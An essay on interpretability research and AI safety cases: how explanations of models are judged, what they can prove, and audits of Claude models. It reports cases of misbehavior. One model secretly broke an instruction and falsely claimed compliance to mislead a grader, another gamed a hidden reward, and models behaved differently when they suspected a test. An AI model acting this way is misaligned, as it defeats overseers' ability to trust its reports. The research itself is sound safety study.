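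They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name task, for which earlier researchers had reported one circuit in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. This fits the earlier findings, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, so the low score between them might partly reflect those differences rather than the algorithm for choosing a name.

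Whether two models share a mechanism depends on the task and on how much detail the explanations include. Every network with the same behavior implements an explanation that records only inputs and outputs, but hardly any other network implements one that records every activation exactly. Sun and Toneva argue that a definition of equivalence fails if it ignores the level of detail. "The same mechanism" is therefore incomplete, as "a valid explanation" is. But once researchers have set the task and the level of detail, they can't also choose whether two models share a mechanism.

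### Behavior that nobody asked about

People often want to know a model's mechanism so they can predict what it will do in cases they haven't thought of, including dangerous ones. *Evaluating Explanations* counts this as a virtue called fruitfulness, meaning success beyond the problem an explanation was designed to solve. There is no obvious reason to expect fruitfulness from an explanation fitted to a fixed set of questions.

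New predictions are good evidence, because explanations that do equally well on old questions often differ on new ones. Suppose someone has studied the two-unit network only on ordinary runs and explained it by the circuit with A alone. If A is then stuck at 0 while X is 1, this explanation predicts an output of 0, but the network outputs 1 because B still works.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of discovery to testing two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. The paper uses the example to argue that what researchers can identify depends on which interactions are available to them. The example also supports the realist, because the filing was magnetized before the test, which shows that a new question can reveal a difference that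 already existed.

But we can't always choose between explanations by how well they predict. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions in every experiment. Someone who believes that validity is relative can also value fruitfulness. An explanation that works on many questions is more valuable than one that works on a few, but its range is still limited.

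A related objection is that researchers can reuse what they learn about a component. If every explanation applied to only one behavior, they would have to start from scratch with each new behavior. But Makou and colleagues note that several studies have found shared components in circuits for related tasks. Other studies have found similar "successor heads", which help produce the next item in a sequence, in different families of models. Once researchers have worked out what such a head does in one task, they have a good first guess about what it does in others.

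Reuse is only a first guess, though, because a component can matter to many tasks for an uninteresting reason. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small model chose between two capitals for a country. Setting 12 selected units to zero reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27 percent, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 units reduced the lead by 24 percent. By the usual standards, Yavuz had found a reusable mechanism for recalling capitals.

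But when Yavuz replaced the units' activations with values from other capital questions, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they carried little information about any particular capital. The model depended on a roughly constant signal from these units. In the two-step experiment, the selected units' activations did vary with the question, and a group chosen for one question worked on rephrasings of it but had much less effect on other questions.

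Knowledge of components can apply to many behaviors, but researchers still have to establish which ones. The claim "this head copies the name it attends to" may hold for thousands of tasks or only one, and how widely it holds is a fact about the network.

### Choosing a question to suit the answer

If validity depends on the question, a researcher might choose a question that makes a favorite explanation look good. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised this problem in 1987 for van Fraassen's account of explanation, which lets the person asking decide what kind of fact is relevant. They argued that without limits on that choice, almost anything can explain almost anything. The proof that an unrestricted alignment map can match nearly any algorithm to a network raises a similar problem.

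*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework doesn't prevent this. The framework only requires researchers to report their choices, so readers can see, for example, that a method was limited to a short list of candidates.

The paper does prove, as a partial safeguard, that if some allowed explanation answers every question perfectly, dropping questions can add perfect explanations but never remove any. In the two-unit network, dropping the questions about interventions lets the circuit with A alone tie with the correct circuit but not beat it.

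The safeguard disappears when no allowed explanation is perfect, as is usual with simplified accounts of large models. Suppose a researcher allows only circuits with one unit and tests them on ordinary runs, on runs with A set to 1, and on runs with B set to 1. A alone and B alone each fail one of these tests. If the researcher drops the test with B set to 1, A alone becomes the only perfect explanation. Every reported number would be correct, but a reader could easily conclude that B does nothing.

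This is a serious problem for research practice, but it doesn't make the answers subjective. "A alone predicts the output on ordinary runs and when A is set to 1" is true whatever the researcher prefers, but it doesn't justify concluding that "A is the mechanism". Realists have the same problem, since they can also choose tests that their favorite explanation will pass.

The purpose of an explanation puts some limits on which questions to ask. Someone who plans to edit A and B needs to know what happens when either one changes, so questions that omit B are inadequate for that purpose, however well A scores. Choosing the questions before running the tests would also help, as it does in psychology and medicine.

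### "A circuit" and "the circuit"

Many published claims seem to go beyond the question the researchers tested. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them, using three levels. The lowest level covers correlations, and the next covers the effects of interventions. The highest covers claims about what would have happened in a particular case, or that a mechanism is necessary or unique. For example, researchers might show that changing some components changes the output, and then describe those components as "the circuit" for the task.

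Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5 percent had wording that could suggest a higher level than the method supported. The rate averaged 64 percent in papers on circuit discovery and 35 percent in papers on practical applications.

These figures depend on how one reads ordinary phrases. "The circuit" may just mean "the circuit we found", and many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read the information. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting claims that relied solely on such conventions, the rate fell to 47 percent. A language model did the main scoring, and it agreed only moderately with other models. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers and found that 84 percent needed no correction. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

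In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) asked whether papers state the assumptions a test needs to single out one mechanism. Activation swaps, for instance, require the assumption that the swap doesn't activate another path that is normally dormant. They audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section devoted to such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without separating the two, and three did so to some extent.

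Their larger audit covered 30 papers and again found no such sections. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the title and year, so they would usually have missed a section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed its assumptions at all. The ten-paper audit covered the main texts, but only one person coded it and the papers weren't a random sample, so it can't show how common the problem is.

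## What can a safety argument take from an explanation of one property?

A safety argument can take from an explanation of one property the premise that the model has that property, on the stated inputs and to within the stated tolerance. People usually want to conclude that the model is safe enough to use, which requires several more claims, most of them not about the model's internals.

A safety argument usually takes the form of a safety case. Its author starts with a top claim, such as "this coding assistant won't sabotage our products", breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be enough to show that its authors understood the system. They worry that this is no longer true, because developers face pressure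 to move quickly and AI can now write documents that look coherent whether or not anyone understands them.

### From the explanation to the hazard

Let M be the model, A its simplified explanation, P the property and D the input domain. To conclude that a certain hazard won't occur, someone has to establish five things:

1. The property captures the hazard: if M always has P, the hazard can't occur.
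2. The explanation has the property: P holds of A on every input in D.
3. The explanation relates to the model in the direction the property needs: if P holds of A on D, it also holds of M on D.
4. In use, M receives only inputs in D.
5. The model in use is still M.

If all five are true, the hazard can't occur. Suppose the toy network N from earlier controls a pump. Its input x is a sensor reading, its output sets the pump's speed, and the pump breaks if the speed goes above 1. The explanation is E, which clips x to the range 0 to 1, and the domain is all readings up to 10.

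| Step | For the pump | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Property and hazard | the pump is safe at any speed up to 1 | the pump also overheats after an hour at speed 1 |
| 2. Explanation and property | E never exceeds 1 | a mistake in the proof |
| 3. Explanation and model | N equals E for readings up to 10 | someone extends the claim to all readings, although N(20) = 2 |
| 4. Inputs in use | readings never go above 10 | a faulty sensor reports 20 |
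| 5. Same model | nobody has altered N | retraining moves the third unit's threshold from 10 to 5, so a reading of 8 gives 1.3 |

Most of these steps are harder for a language model. In step 1, a property precise enough to check is often narrower than the hazard. A model that refuses every request that names a poison on a list may still help someone who describes the poison without naming it. Step 2 can fail because an explanation in ordinary words can be too vague for anyone to tell whether it has the property.

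The three ways of judging a simplification differ most on step 3. An over-approximation satisfies this step by construction for the property it was built to prove. An exact causal abstraction satisfies it for properties that its translated outputs can express. A high faithfulness score doesn't satisfy it, because the circuit can differ from the model on the inputs that matter most. For example, the circuit for choosing a name differed from GPT-2 on most of the inputs that GPT-2 got wrong.

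An engineer can make step 4 true for the pump by adding a switch that cuts the power when the reading passes 10. Nobody has a comparable switch that restricts a model to "prompts like the ones we tested", and circuits often fail on variants of a task that a person would call the same. The people who know the inputs may also not know the model. Barrett and colleagues consider a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They conclude that such customers would benefit if developers gave them a safety case for the underlying model to include in their own, but that developers don't currently do this.

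Step 5 can fail without anyone noticing, because developers retrain models and give them new tools. Barrett and colleagues list capability growth during the period a claim covers as one of the challenges to their example case. Using the explanation to edit the model can also make step 5 fail, because it produces a different model. The explanation can predict the result of the edit only if its claim covered that kind of intervention.

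### When a simplification is true enough

Every simplified explanation is false in some respect, but Barrett and colleagues argue that it can still be evidence in a safety case. They draw on the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea of a "felicitous falsehood", an idealization or simplification that isn't strictly true but is true enough for the purpose. They want whoever writes a safety case to find every simplification in it and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand.

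For readings up to 15, E is wrong by at most 0.5. That is true enough if the pump breaks only above a speed of 1.5, but not if it breaks above 1.2, because a reading of 13 gives a speed of 1.3. The decision therefore sets the tolerance, along with the property and the domain, so a safety case is one of the few places where a researcher doesn't have to choose these arbitrarily.

We know exactly what E leaves out for N, but for a large model, usually no one knows how big the omitted part can get, so "true enough" could become an excuse. Barrett and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring decision-makers to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They must also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

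Barrett and colleagues tried their method on the robotics scenario and on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They found that looking for simplifications was one of the most valuable additions to normal practice, and the exercise led them to change the system and the decision as well as the argument. They designed the tests of understanding but didn't give them to anyone, and the trials weren't real deployment decisions, so it is still unknown whether the method leads to better decisions.

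### Combining claims that allow exceptions

A safety case has to combine claims about many properties. If the claims are proved, combining them adds no uncertainty. For example, if one proof shows that N is never below 0, and another shows that N never exceeds 1 for readings up to 10, then N stays between 0 and 1 for readings up to 10. The same is true of a hundred proofs, although the combined claim covers only the inputs that all of them cover.

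Claims with exceptions don't combine so well. Ten claims that each fail on up to 1 percent of inputs may fail on different inputs, as the steps of an explanation can, so a safety case has to assume that on 10 percent of inputs at least one claim fails. With a hundred such claims, the figure is 100 percent, so together they guarantee nothing.

Confidence also falls as claims are combined. If a researcher has 95 percent confidence in each of ten claims, the guaranteed confidence in all ten together is only 50 percent. Guaranteeing 95 percent overall requires 99.5 percent confidence in each. For a claim that failures occur on at most 1 percent of inputs, that raises the number of failure-free tests needed from 299 to 528.

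A model can pass a long run of tests and still fail many times when people use it on a large scale. Suppose a researcher draws 10,000 independent inputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/10,000, so the researcher can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.03 percent. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number might be zero, but the tests can't rule out 300,000.

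This limit also assumes that the inputs in deployment resemble the sample. If no kind of input is more than k times as common in deployment as it was in the sample, the failure rate in deployment is at most k times the limit. With k = 100, the limit rises from 0.03 percent to 3 percent. If an attacker finds one prompt that causes a failure and sends it every time, no useful k exists.

In some cases, the explanation adds nothing to such a test. Suppose the explanation never produces the harmful output. Then it disagrees with the model every time the model does, so a limit on disagreements is also a limit on harm. But a researcher who can recognize the harm in the model's outputs could check those 10,000 outputs directly and get the same limit without the explanation. To be useful, the explanation must support a conclusion about untested inputs or reveal something the outputs don't show.

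### Finding a mechanism

A model's outputs don't always show whether it thinks it's in a test. That belief also matters directly to step 4, because a model that can tell tests from real use may behave well only in tests.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with being tested, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 percent. They could conclude that the 0 percent had partly measured the model's ability to recognize tests, but not that 8 percent was the true rate, since the subtraction only partly solved the problem. Nanda, Engels and colleagues also warn that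 it is hard to verify that a change like this comes from reduced awareness of being tested rather than from a side effect of the intervention.

The researchers understood very little of how Sonnet 4.5 worked, but they didn't need to understand more. One good demonstration is enough to show that a model has a particular mechanism, whatever the rest of the model does.

Anthropic used a more general tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool, which consists of two copies of a language model trained together. The first turns an activation into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. A more accurate reconstruction earns a higher reward. The reward doesn't require the text to be true, but the researchers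 found that the texts became more informative during training.

They used these texts to look for *unverbalized evaluation awareness*, where the model suspects a test but doesn't say so. For each transcript, a grader read the texts for 50 random positions in the model's responses. If any of the 50 referred to a test, the transcript counted as aware. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own words.

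Researchers can't directly check what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as it should. The measure rose when they steered the model toward believing it was being tested and fell when they steered the model away from that belief. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote prompts to be more realistic. They conclude that the method can detect unspoken awareness of being tested and compare evaluations, but that a score of 20 percent doesn't mean the model believes 20 percent of the time that it is being tested.

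The 5 percent line is also uncertain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based it on 50 transcripts of real coding work, of which the method flagged 2, both conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 percent, so an evaluation that scores just above 5 percent may not differ from ordinary use. The steering results are better evidence that the measure tracks something real.

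The texts also helped explain odd behavior that the auditors had already noticed.

| Behavior | What the texts suggested | What the researchers found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language | the model had decided that the user was really a speaker of that language | training examples with translated prompts and untranslated answers |
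| Opus 4.6 gave 491 as the answer to a sum although its calculating tool had returned 492 | the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that | a separate analysis showed that the precomputed answer had more influence than the tool's |

The second finding matters because a model that misreports a tool's result might be trying to deceive the user. References to deception appeared in the texts, but only when the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the mismatch between its answer and the tool's result but hadn't planned to deceive. That conclusion covers one kind of behavior in the transcripts they examined, so it doesn't establish the much broader claim that Opus 4.6 doesn't plan to deceive.

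They needed the other evidence because the texts often contain false statements. A text about a passage of Korean history might name a source that the passage never mentions. Statements about general themes were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several positions were right more often than those that didn't. But the researchers could measure this only for statements about the prompt, because they couldn't check statements about what the model was thinking.

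### Ruling a mechanism out

A safety case usually needs to show that the model has no mechanism that would cause some harm. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) reports that Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

One reading of 20 is enough to show that N can exceed 1, but to show that it can't on some domain, a researcher has to account for every unit. A perfect analysis of the first two units would prove that their combined contribution never exceeds 1, but the third unit's contribution would still be unknown. A claim that something never happens is always partly a claim about whatever the explanation leaves out. An over-approximation can support such a claim because it allows for everything the original can do, whereas a circuit can't by itself because the researcher has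 deliberately left out the rest of the model.

In one test from the audit of Opus 4.6, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. The model said it suspected a test more often than the texts showed, which is a clear miss. Its remark about a test takes up a small part of a response thousands of words long, so 50 random positions can easily miss it. If 20 positions out of 3,000 revealed the suspicion, a random 50 would miss them all about seven times in ten. But the texts didn't mention a test even at positions right next to the remark, so reading more of them might not have been enough.

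A negative result can also depend on where in the network researchers look. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. When they read activations from just before the middle of the network, the texts increasingly referred to those flaws. Two-thirds of the way through, the texts mentioned some of the model's particular biases, but not the idea that connected them. An auditor with only the readings from two-thirds of the way through could have missed the model's motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suspect that a model may hold some information it can't put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behavior.

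"Tells us little" is too pessimistic, though, if researchers know how often their method misses. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 models have a hidden motive, and an audit finds it in 60 of them and never raises a false alarm. Of the 940 models that pass, 40 have the motive, so passing reduces the risk from 10 percent to about 4 percent. If the audit finds 95 of the 100, passing reduces the risk to about 0.6 percent, which would be real evidence that a model has no hidden motive, even if the explanation of the model is very incomplete.

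Researchers can estimate the miss rate by planting motives in models and having other people look for them, as in the test with the scoring system. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the planted motives differ from real ones. The planted motive in that test came partly from documents that described the flaws in plain language, which may have made the motive unusually easy to express in words. A motive that arose by itself in training might be much harder to find.

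### Proving claims over a small domain

Some researchers want to avoid estimates like these by proving claims that hold without exception over domains small enough for a verifier to check. They would treat a language model more like a large program that engineers have to debug. Engineers can prove that certain routines in a web browser never misuse memory, even though nobody can prove that the browser will never crash.

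Researchers would first find the mechanism responsible for a behavior. A verifier would then search the domain for any input on which the behavior occurs while the mechanism is inactive, or the reverse. Next, the researchers would change the mechanism so that the behavior stops and nothing else in the domain changes. Finally, they would prove the resulting claim, which might be that no input in the domain leads to a forbidden word, or that one part of the network can't bypass a safety check unless a particular feature is active.

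These explanations wouldn't have to be unique. If two explanations pass but describe different mechanisms, each supports the conclusion. An explanation that missed a second mechanism producing the same behavior would fail, because the search would find an input that triggers it.

This proposal follows the indexing approach and would make steps 2 and 3 as strong as they can be. It helps less with step 1, because a list of forbidden words captures few hazards completely. Step 4 depends on the product, because a developer can enforce the domain of a tool that accepts only a form with fixed fields, but not that of a general chatbot. A domain can be far too large to test one input at a time and still be small in practice. Ten-word prompts from a 100-word vocabulary give 100^10 inputs, or a hundred billion billion, but few people would want a chatbot limited to those 100 words.

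No one has carried out all three stages on a leading language model. Attention is the main obstacle for verifiers, and supporters of the approach suggest replacing it with something easier to analyze. The proofs would then apply to the redesigned models, so a developer would have to deploy those models to benefit from the proofs.

### Hazards that nobody has listed

Step 1 starts with a hazard that someone has named, so a safety case could prove many properties and still miss a hazard that no one thought of. Finding such hazards was one of the original reasons for looking inside models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse engineering models might help researchers identify new safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of future models.

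One answer is to choose broad properties. For example, if a model behaves the same whether or not it classifies its situation as a test, ordinary tests become much more informative about every kind of harm. Another kind of broad property limits a system to a list of permitted actions. If an agent can only issue three harmless commands, nobody has to list the harmful ones. But a permitted action can cause harm at the wrong moment, and broad properties are harder to prove. For the small digit-recognition network, a proof about every digit's score required almost the whole network.

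General audits are another answer. An auditor doesn't have to decide what to look for before reading the texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produce. The researchers find it hard to imagine what question would have led them to the same observation about the answers in Russian. People had already noticed that behavior, so a better example of discovery comes from the audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. The texts described this line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had written nothing about a grader.

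Once an audit has found something like this, researchers can state it as a property and test it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in a simple setting where the user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number but the instructions reveal a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the text for one activation so that it referred to a penalty, turned the original and edited text back into activations, and used the difference to steer the model, which then gave odd numbers much more often. But the behavior was fragile and seemed not to occur at all in the public version of the model.

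General audits can't show that the list of hazards is complete. Each activation produces about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of text, so a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million. The researchers consider anything longer impractical to read in full. In their test with the hidden motive, AI auditors with these texts were better at finding the motive but didn't find significantly more of the odd behaviors it led to.

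The most ambitious answer is to reverse engineer the whole model. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher, defends this as a long-term bet. Gao wants circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behavior, and expects deep understanding to carry over when models change, while shallower methods may not. If this worked, it would help with step 5 and with unlisted hazards. Researchers who thought of a new hazard could consult the explanation they already had.

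Many researchers doubt that the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability will work, and Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that it is probably dead. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give several reasons, including that models tend to compensate when researchers remove a part, and that describing activations as combinations of a few labeled features leaves errors that show no sign of going away.

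Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of each unit's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of the units in a language model interpretable, by its most generous measure. If the new estimate holds up, it removes one of the main reasons to think full reverse engineering is hopeless.

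The remainder still matters for a safety case. In a model with a million units, 2 to 4 percent of the poles would be 40,000 to 80,000. Knowing each unit's main function also doesn't establish what the units do in combination. According to testingthewaters, Goodfire reports that removing the weakest 92 percent of unit activations in one kind of model raises its average prediction error by only 2.9 percent. That average is impressive, but a rare and dangerous behavior could depend on the weak activations and hardly affect it.

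Even with a complete explanation of a model, someone would have to ask whether the model can do a particular harmful thing, or notice a part that looks wrong. Programmers have the full source code of their programs and still overlook serious bugs for years. Full reverse engineering would make questions about particular harms much easier to answer, which is a good reason to want it.

Both laboratories discussed here have moved toward narrower questions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had shifted from trying to reverse engineer networks completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a safety problem and measure progress with a *proxy task*, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have planted in a model. They see more ambitious work as one bet among several, and think it should also show progress on such tasks.

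Proxy tasks have the same weakness as any narrow property, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge it. A lie detector that responds only to explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a test and miss every strategic lie. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that scores of this kind will crowd out understanding. Its example is turning activations into text. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given text, and the text may describe thoughts the model never had. This is a fair warning against relying on the texts alone, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present them mainly as a source of hypotheses to check by other methods.

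Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks' mechanisms and now gives more weight to work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The main applications are monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. The team changed its priorities partly because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

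These priorities suit claims that a particular property is present, because an investigation into causes starts with behavior someone has already seen, and a monitor needs a description of what to look for. Lindsey's team also continues basic research on how models think and generalize, which may be more likely to reveal a hazard nobody has listed.
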